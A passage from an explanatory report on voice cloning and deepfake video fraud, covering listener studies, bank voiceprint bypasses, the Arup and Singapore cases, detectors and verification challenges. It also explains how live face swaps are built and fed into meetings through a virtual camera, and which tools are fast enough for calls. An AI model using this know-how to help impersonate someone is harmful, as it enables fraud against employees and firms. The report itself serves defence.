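where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A d′ of zero means that listeners can't tell the difference at all. Here it is 0.31 − 0.20, or about 0.1, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In another experiment the artificial voices were not copies of anyone, and listeners did much better, labelling 41% of them as human against 81% of the real ones. The third experiment mixed all three types. The clones again came close to the real voices, at 70% against 72%.

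The clones did better here than in the American study, perhaps because of how the researchers prepared them. They gave the software about four minutes of each voice, discarded takes with obvious faults, and removed breaths and other noises from both the real and artificial recordings. An impostor can prepare a voicemail this way, but not a live conversation.

The first two experiments used the same recordings of real voices, yet listeners labelled 81% of them human in one and 62% in the other. People evidently judge a voice partly by comparison with the others they have just heard. This complicates the main finding of the largest study so far, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), which is a drop in listeners' accuracy on real speech. Its data are 35,532 judgements from 1,768 people who played an online game with recordings from 138 speech programs. Players correctly identified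 64.1% of the real speech, down from 72.7% in a similar game in 2021. Their accuracy on fakes barely changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%.

Müller and Choong conclude that people have grown more suspicious of genuine recordings. Some of the fall could instead be a comparison effect like the one Lavan and colleagues found, since real speech seems less distinctive among better fakes. The selection of genuine recordings had also changed since 2021. The stable figure for fakes is misleading too, because many of the 138 programs were old or weak. Players caught only 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, almost exactly what Barrington and colleagues found.

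Practice helped players a little. They were shown the answer each time, and their accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after more than 15, then stopped improving after about 20. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial voices but did not make their answers more accurate.

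### Two results below chance

Two studies from 2026 report that people do worse than guessing, but in both the result depends on how the researchers counted.

In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) used the opening lines of phone scams, which are closer to real fraud than the neutral sentences in most other experiments. They wrote four scripts, including a bank warning and a lottery win. Human speakers and a speech program each delivered every script once calmly and once urgently, making 16 recordings. The 22 participants gave the right answer 37.5% of the time.

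The researchers compare this with a 50% chance of guessing correctly, but they counted "unsure" answers as wrong. Someone who guessed blindly and chose "unsure" a quarter of the time would also score 37.5%. The fairer conclusion is that participants could not tell the difference, and the study's d′ of about zero supports this. The study also provides little evidence about impersonation, because the artificial voices were stock voices that did not imitate anyone.

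Participants took pauses, hesitations and an "um" as signs of a human speaker, although the researchers had written the same hesitations into the scripts for both the human and the artificial voices. Some participants judged clear or monotonous human speakers to be artificial. The 41% who had received cybersecurity training made about as many mistakes as everyone else.

In the other study, *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026) asked 47 people to mark the parts of a recording that sounded artificial. For fully artificial recordings, participants marked less than half of the speech, which the researchers describe as below chance. But a listener who was certain that a recording was fake would still get a low score if they marked only its two worst moments. A more useful finding is that warning participants had no clear effect on accuracy. The researchers told some that the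 recordings came from someone attacking the platform's users and others that they came from a promising new technology.

### A recording in a test and a call at work

Experiments that ask participants to judge whether a voice is real probably overestimate how often an unsuspecting employee would notice a clone. Participants know that some of the voices are fake. They give the sound their full attention, they can often replay it, and nobody is hurrying them. An accounts clerk who answers the phone is thinking about the payment. If the chief executive has already emailed to say that a call is coming, the clerk also has a reason to accept the voice before hearing it. Barrington and colleagues likewise expect people to be easier to fool when they are paying less attention to the voice.

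The rarity of fake calls makes them even harder to catch. Half the recordings in the online game were fake. If instead only one call in 10,000 were fake, a clerk who judged voices as accurately as the listeners in the American study would have a 61% chance of suspecting it, but she would also suspect about 3,260 genuine calls. She could not follow up that many false alarms, so she would learn to ignore all but her strongest suspicions and would miss more of the fakes.

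Barrington and colleagues' comparison of speakers is closer to a fraudulent call, because the participants were not looking for fakes. But its 80% figure does not measure how often a fraud would succeed, because participants compared strangers' voices. An employee may have known the boss's voice for years and might notice a wrong intonation. No experiment described here tested listeners on the voices of their colleagues.

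A real call also gives a suspicious employee more evidence to judge. Participants in the American study judged longer and unscripted recordings more accurately. In a follow-up with 30 listeners, 57% of answers were correct for the typical recording of someone reading aloud and 77% for the typical unscripted one, although the researchers could not fully separate the effect of length from that of spontaneity. They suggest keeping the caller talking with open-ended questions. That advice helps only someone who already has doubts, and a caller using live voice conversion can answer spontaneously.

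### The voice as a bank password

Some banks let customers identify themselves on the phone by voice. Here an impostor doesn't have to persuade an employee, because a program makes the decision. When customers enrol, they repeat a phrase, and an encoder like those in cloning systems turns it into a list of numbers, the voiceprint. On later calls the program makes a new list and compares the two. A common measure is

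similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a is the stored list and b the new one. The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and lower the more they differ. The bank accepts the caller if the similarity exceeds a threshold. It can't set the threshold very high, because the same person sounds different with a cold, on another phone or in the street.

Clark and colleagues measured voices' similarity to a genuine recording of the speaker on a scale up to 100. With clean recordings, ZONOS3-Mini's clones scored 83.4 on average, while a second genuine recording of the same person scored only 70.7. With everyday recordings, real speech scored slightly higher than the clones, at 79.3 compared with 77.3. A similarity threshold low enough to admit most genuine customers would also admit many of these clones.

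The comparison is only indirect evidence about banks, which use other programs and receive their audio by phone. The developers also used the same measuring program in the last stage of training, though the clean score was already 83.1 before that. In a test of an early version, clones scored 58 for similarity to the recording they were made from and 52 for similarity to another recording of the same speaker. A bank would compare the clone with its own recording of the customer, which the impostor doesn't have.

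When Wang and colleagues presented VALL-E, they warned that it could be misused to fool voice identification. A month later, in February 2023, Joseph Cox, a reporter for the technology site Motherboard, did this with a different tool on his own account at Lloyds Bank in Britain. He cloned his voice with ElevenLabs' software and played the phrase "my voice is my password" to the bank's automated phone line. The first attempts failed, but after he made the clone sound more natural, the system let him in, and he could hear his balance and recent transactions. Besides the clone, he needed only his date of birth, which is rarely secret. Lloyds replied that voice identification was still safer than the security questions it had replaced.

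In May 2023 Sherrod Brown, then chair of the US Senate's banking committee, wrote to the heads of several large financial firms to ask how they protected customers who used voice identification. In March 2024 OpenAI, which had built a system that could clone a voice from 15 seconds of speech, called for banks to phase out voice authentication for access to accounts.

Some banks kept using voice checks. In November 2024 the BBC reporter Shari Vahl used a clone of her own voice to pass the checks at Santander and at Halifax, which belongs to the same group as Lloyds. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Federal Reserve conference that some institutions still accepted a voiceprint as authorization to move large sums. A bank that keeps the check can reduce the risk by also requiring something a recording can't provide, such as approval in an app on the customer's registered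 phone.

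## 2024: video calls with false colleagues

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video meeting with what looked like the firm's chief financial officer and several colleagues. All the other participants were fake. He then sent the thieves HK$200 million, about US$25.6 million. The case became the best-known example of deepfake fraud. The Hong Kong police described a simpler method than faking a face during a live conversation, though people often cite the case as proof that criminals can do this.

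### The Arup fraud

The first message arrived in mid-January, according to the South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam*. It seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain and concerned a secret transaction. Chen and Magramo report in *Finance worker pays out $25 million after video call* that the employee suspected a phishing email. But he accepted an invitation to what The Standard's *200m lost following CFOs order in meeting* calls an "encrypted trading meeting" with four to six other people. Some of them looked and sounded like head-office staff he knew, and he put his doubts aside.

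The employee had little to do in the meeting except introduce himself briefly. The false finance chief gave instructions about investments and transfers, then ended the meeting abruptly. Within a week the employee made 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts. The impostors also contacted other staff in the office by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video call. The employee discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office, which The Standard reported was about a week after the transfers. The police received a report on 29 January.

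*A deepfake 'CFO' tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) gives a shorter timeline, with only a week between the first contact and the company's inquiry. The dates of the first message and the police report fit The Standard's version better.

In May 2024 Arup confirmed that it was the victim and told Prakash that the fraud had involved fake voices and images but that its internal systems were intact. It declined to give Construction Briefing details because the investigation was still open (*Arup employee falls victim to US$25 million deepfake video call scam*). The public account of the meeting and the transfers so far comes almost entirely from the police and from reporters who attended their briefing.

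Officers also spoke about other crimes at the briefing, which caused some confusion. Chen and Magramo mention six arrests "in connection with such scams", which a reader could easily mistake for arrests in the Arup case. The police had arrested nobody in that case, according to a news agency report in Hong Kong Free Press (2024). In late 2025 the investigation was still open and the thieves still unidentified, according to the University of Hawaiʻi–West Oʻahu's *Arup Deekfake Scam Forensic Analysis*.

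### Live faces or recordings

Tech Monitor quoted Baron Chan, the police superintendent who presented the case, as saying he believed the fraudster had downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add fake voices. Chan also told reporters that the videos were pre-recorded and involved no dialogue with the victim, according to Hong Kong Free Press.

The fullest official statement is the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply from the Secretary for Security to a legislator in June 2024. The police believed that the thieves had made the whole conference beforehand from public video clips and voice recordings of the executive. There was "no interaction between the informant and the fraudster". After giving his instructions, the fraudster made an excuse to end the meeting and sent further payment orders by instant message.

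The employee's self-introduction is compatible with this account, because a recording can leave a gap for him to speak and nobody on screen has to respond to what he says.

The public evidence indicates that the false participants were recordings. The police concluded this from their investigation, but in the reply the Secretary mentioned no recovered file or software that would prove it. The conclusion covers only the group meeting, so the one-to-one calls to other employees might have been live.

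The case shows that fabricated recordings of several colleagues could persuade an employee who was already suspicious, but not that criminals could hold a conversation behind a false face. If Chan was right, the thieves may not have needed to generate the faces, because they could have combined genuine footage with cloned voices. That would resemble the false Klitschko calls of 2022, in which the callers apparently played clips from a real interview.

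Later accounts nonetheless describe the recordings as live deepfakes. ETC Journal (2025) attributes the theft to a gang capable of a "multi-participant, real-time deepfake meeting". *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) cites the Arup transfer to show that live face-swapping is a real threat, although the paper's own experiment is much better evidence of what the technology can do.

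Other fraudsters have relied on recordings. In May 2024 an employee of a multinational trading company spent nearly 30 minutes in a video conference with a false finance chief and sent almost HK$4 million. The Hong Kong police believed that the impostor had altered public videos and played them during the call. In 2026 the Singapore police obtained footage of a fake meeting of senior officials. All the speech came through one account and did not match the speakers' lips, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026). Both faults suggested that the fraudsters had laid false speech over recordings.

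### How live face replacement works

In live face replacement, an operator sits in front of an ordinary camera while a program changes the operator's face into someone else's. The program processes the video frame by frame and must handle at least 20 frames per second for the video to look smooth.

It first finds the face and marks points on it, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It uses these points to follow the face from frame to frame, cut it out and turn it to a standard position.

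Next, the program generates a new face. The original deepfake method used one encoder and two decoders, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping*, explain. The encoder E learns to reduce pictures of either person to a shared description. One decoder learns to rebuild the operator's face from that description, and the other learns to rebuild the boss's. During the call, the program sends the operator's face through the boss's decoder:

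new face = D_boss(E(operator's face))

The encoder passes on the operator's expression and head direction, and the decoder supplies the boss's features, so the boss on the screen smiles when the operator does.

This method must be trained on pictures of both people, and retrained for each new target. Many newer programs need only a photograph of the target. A face-recognition network turns the photograph into a list of numbers, much as a voice encoder does with a recording. The generator then combines that list with the operator's expression, pose and lighting.

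The program must then fit the new face into the original picture without a visible edge. It can do so by mixing the two:

final frame = M × new face + (1 − M) × original frame

M is 1 in the middle of the face and 0 outside it, and changes gradually in between. The hair, neck and background are still the operator's, so it helps if the operator resembles the target. Firc and colleagues matched each volunteer in their experiment to targets of the same gender and ethnic group, because a mismatch in either spoils a swap more reliably than anything else.

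Finally, the program sends the finished frames to a virtual camera, software that the computer treats as a webcam. The meeting application receives the altered video as it would real video, so the attacker does not have to break into the application or the network.

An impostor can also use a virtual camera to play a prepared video, and *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes both uses. The impostor can correct faults in a prepared video before the call and show half a dozen colleagues at once, but the video can't answer an unforeseen question. A live operator can, but any fault appears on the screen immediately, and impersonating several talkative colleagues would take several operators. The operator also needs a matching voice, through live voice conversion or mimicry.

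A related technique, reenactment, animates a picture of the boss with the operator's movements. The operator's hair and room matter less because the program alters the boss's picture rather than the operator's.

### What live systems could do by 2026

After the theft, Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, tried to make a live deepfake of himself with open-source software. He told the World Economic Forum in *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025) that it took about 45 minutes and that the result "wasn't particularly convincing".

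By September 2025, tests for *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) had produced face swaps from a single photograph at almost the speed of a live call. Ten minutes of high-definition video took 11 to 12 minutes to process, and a lower resolution would have allowed it to run in real time. *PersonaLive! Expressive Portrait Image Animation for Live Streaming* (Li, Pun and colleagues, 2025) made reenactment 7 to 22 times faster than earlier diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in repeated steps. In August 2026, *LiveAnimate* (2026) reported nearly 20 frames a second with steady quality over three minutes, but at a low resolution and on two expensive data-centre chips.

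Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams*, compared several face-swapping systems on one consumer graphics card, including their own, StreamingSwap. They scored likeness by comparing lists of numbers from a face-recognition network, where 1 is a perfect match. Four of the systems show the range:

| System | Frames per second | Delay in seconds | Likeness to the target person |
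|---|---|---|---|
| InSwapper | 28.6 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| BlendFace | 16.5 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| StreamingSwap | 21.2 | 1.8 | 0.58 |
| DreamID-V | 1.8 | 44.9 | 0.73 |

In October 2026, an impostor with one such card still had to choose between quick replies and a more natural picture. InSwapper is easily fast enough for conversation and needs only a photograph, but it handles each frame separately, which can make the face flicker. StreamingSwap follows the operator's lighting and head movements more closely and stays stable for ten minutes, but it processes frames in batches, which adds a delay of nearly two seconds. The impostor would have to delay the voice equally to match the lips, so every reply would come late. DreamID-V is useful only for preparing a video in advance.

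The quick method already works in live sessions. Firc and colleagues recorded 72 sessions in which volunteers wore a false face, half of them with a tool that uses InSwapper, and followed randomly chosen instructions such as turning the head. A prepared video could not have followed these instructions. The volunteers typically needed 3.6 to 4.0 seconds for each one, compared with 3.1 seconds for people showing their own faces. How well such physical tests expose a swap is a separate question.

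Evidence that criminals use live swaps against companies is weaker. The Record reported that a United Nations agency had found more than ten sellers offering deepfake software on Telegram to criminal groups in Southeast Asia, but a sale doesn't show how the buyer used the software. The Singapore Police Force's *Joint Advisory On Scams Involving Digital Manipulation* (2025), issued with two other agencies, is more direct evidence. It describes "live-streamed" Zoom calls with false executives and says the scammers are believed to have digitally altered their appearance. That would be live replacement, but the advisory calls the use of AI alleged and gives no technical evidence.

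### The Singapore transfer, March 2025

On 24 March, less than two weeks after that advisory, the finance director of a multinational in Singapore received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the company's chief financial officer. The message invited him to a video conference two days later about restructuring the regional business. A supposed lawyer then phoned to stress confidentiality and had him sign a non-disclosure agreement.

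The next day, the impostors told him the conference would start immediately. On Zoom he met a false chief executive, among others, and on 26 March he sent more than US$499,000 to a local company's account. The account belonged to a money mule, and over US$494,000 was soon transferred to Hong Kong.

On 27 March the thieves asked for another US$1.4 million. The director became suspicious and alerted his bank, HSBC, which contacted the police. By the next day the Hong Kong police had frozen all the money that had reached Hong Kong, and the Singapore police had seized the remaining amount, about US$5,000, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025). The title gives the sum in Singapore dollars.

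The police attributed the faces to deepfake technology but did not say whether they were generated live. AI CERTs, a training company, says the attackers cloned the executives "in real time". It also says HSBC noticed the second request, but according to the police, the director noticed it himself. Anyone who chose controls based on AI CERTs' version would rely too much on the bank to notice suspicious requests.

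### Ferrari and WPP

In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. They mentioned a big acquisition, a non-disclosure agreement and the need for "utmost discretion". Neither the number nor the profile picture was the one Vigna usually used. In *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*, Lepido (2024) reconstructed what happened next, using accounts from people familiar with the episode.

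The supposed Vigna phoned and spoke with a convincing southern Italian accent. He said that he was using another number because the matter was confidential, and that the deal required a currency hedge, a transaction that protects against changes in exchange rates. The executive grew suspicious and began to hear slightly mechanical intonations. He apologised, said he needed to identify the caller, and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, at which point the caller hung up.

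This was a phone call without video, so it is not evidence about false faces. The evidence that the voice was cloned is also limited. Lepido's sources were anonymous, and Ferrari declined to comment. The mechanical intonations suggest a program, but they are the impression of someone already suspicious. The question would have exposed a human mimic just as well.

Two months earlier, news emerged that impostors had imitated Mark Read, chief executive of the advertising group WPP, on a Microsoft Teams call. Lepido reports that this elaborate attempt failed but does not say who became suspicious or why, so the case adds little to a comparison of defences.

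The Arup employee and the Ferrari executive both had doubts. The Arup employee let the meeting settle his, although the person he suspected had arranged it. The other participants seemed to be independent witnesses, but they all came from the same source. The Ferrari executive instead asked for information the caller had not supplied. In Singapore, the director became suspicious only after the first payment, when a second, larger request led him to contact his bank. None of the available accounts describes anyone stopping a fraud just by noticing a fault in the video.

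The Ferrari executive also had advantages that an accounts clerk may lack. He knew Vigna well enough to call him by his first name, and they had talked about something other than work that week. A few cases can't show how often such a question works, because a company may never learn that an impostor answered correctly.

### Personal questions

The Hong Kong police recommend, among other things, asking questions during the call to test whether the other person is genuine. Any question that needs a specific spoken answer, even "What did I just say?", will expose a prepared video. A live impostor can answer that one, so exposing a live impostor requires a question about something that the real person knows and a stranger can't find out.

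A good question is about a recent, private and unrecorded event. Dates of birth and job histories are poor choices because they are often public. The question about the book at Ferrari was good if Vigna had mentioned the book in conversation, but much weaker if he had recommended it by email, because an impostor with access to his mailbox could look it up. The politicians who met the false Volkov in 2021 noticed that he knew how they had voted but had no news of Navalny's health.

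Bayes' rule also shows how much a leak weakens this check. Suppose the real boss remembers the answer 90% of the time and an impostor guesses it 5% of the time. A right answer then multiplies the odds that the caller is genuine by 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. An employee who had thought the caller equally likely to be real or fake could now be about 95% sure the caller is real. If the impostor has read the boss's mail and can answer 60% of such questions, a right answer multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the employee should be just 60% sure.

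In this example, the real boss also fails the question one time in ten, because people forget which book they recommended or have recommended several. An employee who treats every wrong answer as proof of fraud will sometimes refuse a genuine instruction, but accepting "I can't remember, I'm boarding" lets an impostor use the same excuse. It is safer to end the call and call the boss back than to ask an easier second question, which would only help an impostor.

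### Agreed passphrases

A passphrase is a word or sentence that people agree on in advance and use to prove who they are. Experts recommended such codewords after a Hong Kong man lost $1.27 million to voice messages that imitated his father, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not blindly trust voice messages’*. Xataka On likens the Ferrari question to a "family password", but the executive made up his question on the spot. With a passphrase, an employee doesn't need to think of a good question under pressure or remember a past conversation to ask about, but everyone who uses the passphrase has to keep it secret.

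The secret phrase can leak whenever someone uses it. Everyone in a meeting hears it, and so does anyone who later plays a recording. An employee may write it in an email or a chat, where a thief who takes over the account can find it. An impostor can also phone an employee, pose as her boss, and demand that she prove her identity first. If she says the phrase, he can use it on her colleague. The person who receives a request should never be the first to say the phrase, and both people should choose a new one after each use.

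Sharing one phrase widely makes a leak more likely. If each of n people has an independent chance p of giving it away in a year, the chance that at least one does so is

P(leak) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, the chance is about 2% for two people but nearly 40% for 50. If every pair of colleagues had its own phrase, 50 people would need 1,225 phrases, and each person would have 49 to remember and would forget them or write them down. It is more practical to give phrases only to the few people who order large payments and those who release them.

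Even a secret phrase is useless if the employee doesn't dare ask for it. Tyler Chan, a senior inspector in the Hong Kong police, said that fraudsters pose as supervisors because subordinates generally don't interrupt them. The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million* reports that the fraudsters claim to be busy and leave right after giving their instructions, which discourages questions. The Ferrari executive apologised before questioning his boss, and a junior clerk with six senior colleagues on the screen would find this harder.

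Executives can make checking easier for staff by asking for it themselves. If the finance chief gives the agreed phrase with every large payment order, a clerk can stop any order that lacks it without having to voice a suspicion. This works only if the executive accepts the same delay on a genuine order. A chief executive who gets even one payment through by getting angry at the question shows staff that anger is an acceptable substitute for the phrase, which an impostor can exploit.

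## Detecting a fake during the call

Detection software can examine a caller's voice and face during the conversation, so the employee doesn't have to challenge a boss and the caller doesn't have to cooperate. In a live challenge, the employee openly asks the caller to whisper, turn sideways or do something else that voice or face converters tend to do badly. Both methods have done well in laboratory tests but become less reliable when impostors switch to a newer generator.

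### What the software looks for

A voice detector typically takes about four seconds of sound and returns a score for how artificial the speech seems. Some detectors measure features that their designers chose, such as signs that no human vocal tract could have produced the sound. Others learn their own features from the raw audio. The best systems usually start from a large model that has learned general patterns of speech from thousands of hours of unlabelled recordings.

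Video detectors look for unnatural skin texture or a seam where the false face meets the real head. Some faults appear only over several frames, such as flicker or a likeness that fades as the head turns. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* uses gaze instead. In a call between two people, the software has access to what the caller's screen is showing, so it can estimate where on that screen the face in the video is looking.

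Developers train a detector to separate recordings labelled real from those labelled fake. The detector may learn any difference that separates the two groups, including a quirk of one generator or of how the recordings were collected. Such a difference can disappear when the generator changes.

Researchers mostly report two measures of how well a detector works. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the detector gives a random fake a more suspicious score than a random genuine recording. Guessing gives 50% and perfect detection gives 100%. The equal error rate is the share of fakes the detector misses when its alarm threshold is set so that it wrongly flags the same share of genuine recordings.

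### From test collections to real fakes

For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, in 52 languages, that users of social media and a free detection website had flagged as suspicious during 2024. Freely available detectors that had done very well on older test collections did badly on this material. One voice detector's AUC fell from 100 to 43, and the best video detector's fell from 96 to 63. The researchers report average drops of 48% for audio, 45% for images and 50% for video, although the three video detectors they list individually lost about 41%. Guessing scores an AUC of 50, so a detector that loses half of a near-perfect score does about as well as guessing.

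Commercial detectors did better, and the best was 89% accurate on audio, 82% on images and 78% on video. The audio figure may be too high, because when the researchers could not trace a recording's origin, they labelled it fake only if at least two commercial detectors agreed. But the collection was unusually hard to classify, since people submit recordings they are unsure about. In *Fit for Purpose?* (2025), the best commercial tool correctly classified 93.5% of a set of political deepfakes and genuine items.

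Retraining free detectors on part of the new collection brought them close to the commercial ones, at 86% on audio and 75% on video, so old training data explained much of the failure. Even the retrained voice detectors lost 18 percentage points when music was playing and 7 when the speech was not in English.

*ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition for detectors of fake voices. The test set contained about 139,000 genuine recordings and 542,000 fakes from 16 kinds of attack, many of them compressed as they would be by a phone or internet service. The people who supplied the fakes first tuned their programs to fool other detectors, as a careful criminal might. Two detectors that had led earlier competitions had equal error rates of 29% and 36%. The best entry reached 8.6% when entrants could use only the supplied training data, and 2.6% when they could add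 other data and pretrained models.

An equal error rate is calculated using a threshold chosen after the correct answers are known, but a bank must set its threshold in advance. At the threshold the organisers had fixed in advance, the winning entry with the 2.6% error rate would have accepted every fake, because its scores were on the wrong scale. Its developers could correct this by calibrating the scores, as the developers of some lower-ranked entries had done.

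### The benchmarks of 2026

Commercial voice detectors now make very few errors on ASVspoof 5. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 0.14% for the detector in its title and between 0.38% and 0.79% for four competitors. The detector in *Teffic-Audio* (2026) was right 98.5% of the time across 14 public collections. But the fakes in ASVspoof 5 date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have had two years to prepare for them.

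Detectors from published research, at least, still perform poorly on unfamiliar material. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them on genuine and fake speech of 180 public figures, collected from seven social media platforms in 14 languages. All 11 had equal error rates between 40% and 50%, where guessing gives 50%. One of them had an equal error rate of 0.15% on a 2019 competition dataset. Training it on a more varied collection lowered its error rate on the social media recordings from 49% to 28%.

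Detectors can also do worse on speech from new generators. Some of these generators build speech from the codes of a neural codec, a learned compression program like the one inside VALL-E. In *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (2026), two detectors with error rates of 8% and 9% on ASVspoof 5 had error rates of 31% to 45% on speech made with newer codecs. Training on that speech lowered the rates to between 10% and 22%, but the same detectors then did worse than guessing on ASVspoof 5. If phone and meeting services use neural codecs to carry ordinary calls, a detector that has learned to recognise a codec will also flag honest callers. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) tries to prevent this by training on real and fake recordings that have both passed through seven such codecs.

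Ordinary compression matters less if the detector has been trained on it. For one detector in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026), the error ranged from 2.9% to 4.5% across types of compression, but from 0.5% to 7.7% across generators. Errors were higher in tests on Russian speech in *Evaluating Generalization and Robustness in Russian Anti-Spoofing* (2026), where even the best detector for each condition had an error of 13% with a common mobile-phone codec, over 23% with two landline codecs and 29% with added noise.

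For video, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, used seven recent programs to generate 2,420 five-second clips of a person speaking. They tested nine detectors trained on an older collection of face swaps. The best had an AUC of 69.7 on the new clips, and five scored below 55. After retraining on clips from one of the seven programs, the best detector scored at least 93 on clips from three commercial programs that were not in its training data. Retraining on clips from either of two other programs helped little or made it worse, so a buyer can't assume that an updated detector will catch fakes made with the next program.

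These clips resemble the prepared recordings in the Arup fraud more than a live face swap. The three programs the researchers ran themselves took 3 to 33 minutes per clip on a data-centre chip.

### One true alarm in 106

The rarity of fake calls, which makes a listener's suspicions unreliable, does the same to a detector's alarms. Suppose that one call in 10,000 is fake, and that a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. Among a million calls there are 100 fakes, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 genuine calls, which is 9,999. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are true, or about one in 106. In general,

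P(fake, given an alarm) = p × d / [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

where p is the share of calls that are fake, d the share of fakes that the detector catches, and f the share of genuine calls that it flags.

A treasury desk, the team that makes a company's payments, might take 200 calls a day. It would get two false alarms a day and a true one about every 53 working days. The false alarms would probably cluster on particular people, such as a director who always calls from a noisy airport or has an accent that was rare in the detector's training data. Staff would learn to ignore alarms about that director, which would make the director a good target for an attacker to imitate.

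The desk can make each alarm more likely to be true by screening only calls that ask for a payment or a change of bank details, since a larger share of these will be fake. That share is unknown, so the table uses three possible values. For each value, it gives the proportion of alarms that are true for three detectors: the one above, one with a 13% error rate, like the best result on mobile-phone speech in the Russian tests, and one with the 0.14% error rate of the newest commercial system.

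| Share of screened calls that are fake | Catches 95%, flags 1% | Catches 87%, flags 13% | Catches 99.86%, flags 0.14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.07% | 6.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 0.7% | 42% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 6.3% | 88% |

If one payment request in 100 is fake, about half of the first detector's alarms are correct, and staff would have reason to take each one seriously. The ASVspoof 5 organisers assumed that 5% of speech was fake when they ranked the entries. At that rate, 83% of the alarms would be correct. A company that reads only competition results could therefore expect far too much of a detector on its own phone lines.

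Adjusting the threshold cannot fix a detector that barely separates real from fake. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) set seven video detectors to flag 5% of real videos. On average, they caught between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes, depending on the generator, compared with the 5% that random flagging at the same rate would catch.

A false alarm does little harm if it only triggers a callback. With one true alarm in 106, staff who spend five minutes on each would spend about nine hours for every fake they catch. That time is well spent if the fake would have cost the company €400,000. An alarm this unreliable can justify checking who is calling, but not accusing the caller. It adds little where the company already calls back about every payment request. It is more useful on calls that nobody would otherwise check, such as one from a supposed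 director who only asks who approves transfers.

### Asking the caller to do something difficult

*DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed testing suspicious callers much as websites test for robots, with a task that is easy for a person and hard for a deepfake program. Face-swapping programs are trained mostly on faces looking towards the camera, with few examples of people pressing their nose or turning right round, so they either fail to show these actions or distort the picture.

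Mittal, Hegde and Memon (2022) tested this idea on video in *GOTCHA*. They filmed 47 people performing eight tasks and made deepfakes from the recordings, for a total of 56,247 short videos. The tasks involved moving the head or body, covering part of the face, deforming it by hand or with an expression, and changing the light on it. The person checking can vary the details, for example by asking for a head turn of 45 degrees to the left and 30 degrees down, so that an impostor can't prepare the right video in advance. Human judges separated real from fake responses with an AUC of 88.6, and a program achieved 80.1.

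*PITCH* did the same for voice calls. One hundred people recorded ordinary speech and 20 tasks, such as whispering, singing, clapping and talking over music. The researchers converted each person's recordings into the voices of the other 99, which produced 1.6 million fakes. They then scored every recording for damage:

damage = ⅓ × [(1 − C) + W + (1 − R/5)]

C is 1 if software recognises the requested task in the recording and 0 otherwise, W is the share of the words' information lost, and R is the sound quality on a scale of 1 to 5. With ordinary speech, this score separated real from fake with an AUC of only 56. The ten best tasks averaged 88.7. Playing instrumental music in the background gave 98 and speaking with a hand cupped over the mouth gave 97, but clapping gave 51.

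The tasks also helped people who had no software. In an equal mix of convincing fakes and real recordings, listeners correctly judged 52% of ordinary speech, 70% of whispers and 85% of recordings made with a cupped mouth. They averaged 72.6% across ordinary speech and the ten best tasks, compared with 87.7% for the software. Listeners who could change their answer after seeing the software's result reached 79.4%. They switched to the software's answer only 45% of the time when it was right and they were wrong, but 30% of the time when it was wrong and they were right. Replacing less confident listeners' answers with the software's raised accuracy to 84.5%, still below the software alone.

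Each task takes about six seconds, and most participants said they were willing to do any of the ten. But they were study volunteers, and a clerk may find it even harder to ask the chief executive to whisper through a cupped hand than to ask for a passphrase.

### Whether newer generators still fail

Individual tasks go out of date. Six of the nine tasks in an earlier voice study, *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023), no longer worked against the newer converter used for *PITCH*. *PITCH* argues that some vocal task will always defeat a deepfake because the programs don't simulate the physics of speech, but its own results weaken this argument. It attributes the converter's trouble with high-pitched speech to a lack of high-pitched voices in the converter's training data, which a developer could add without simulating the physics of speech. *PITCH* also did not test commercial cloning services such as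 ElevenLabs.

The best recent evidence on video comes from Firc and colleagues, who compared 72 face-swap sessions with 36 sessions in which the same six volunteers showed their own faces. A detector that had never been trained on the two swapping programs had an AUC of 87.8 while the volunteers sat still. The AUC rose to 98.8 when averaged over several random gestures. Live challenges could therefore still expose face swaps in October 2026, at least when software judged the result.

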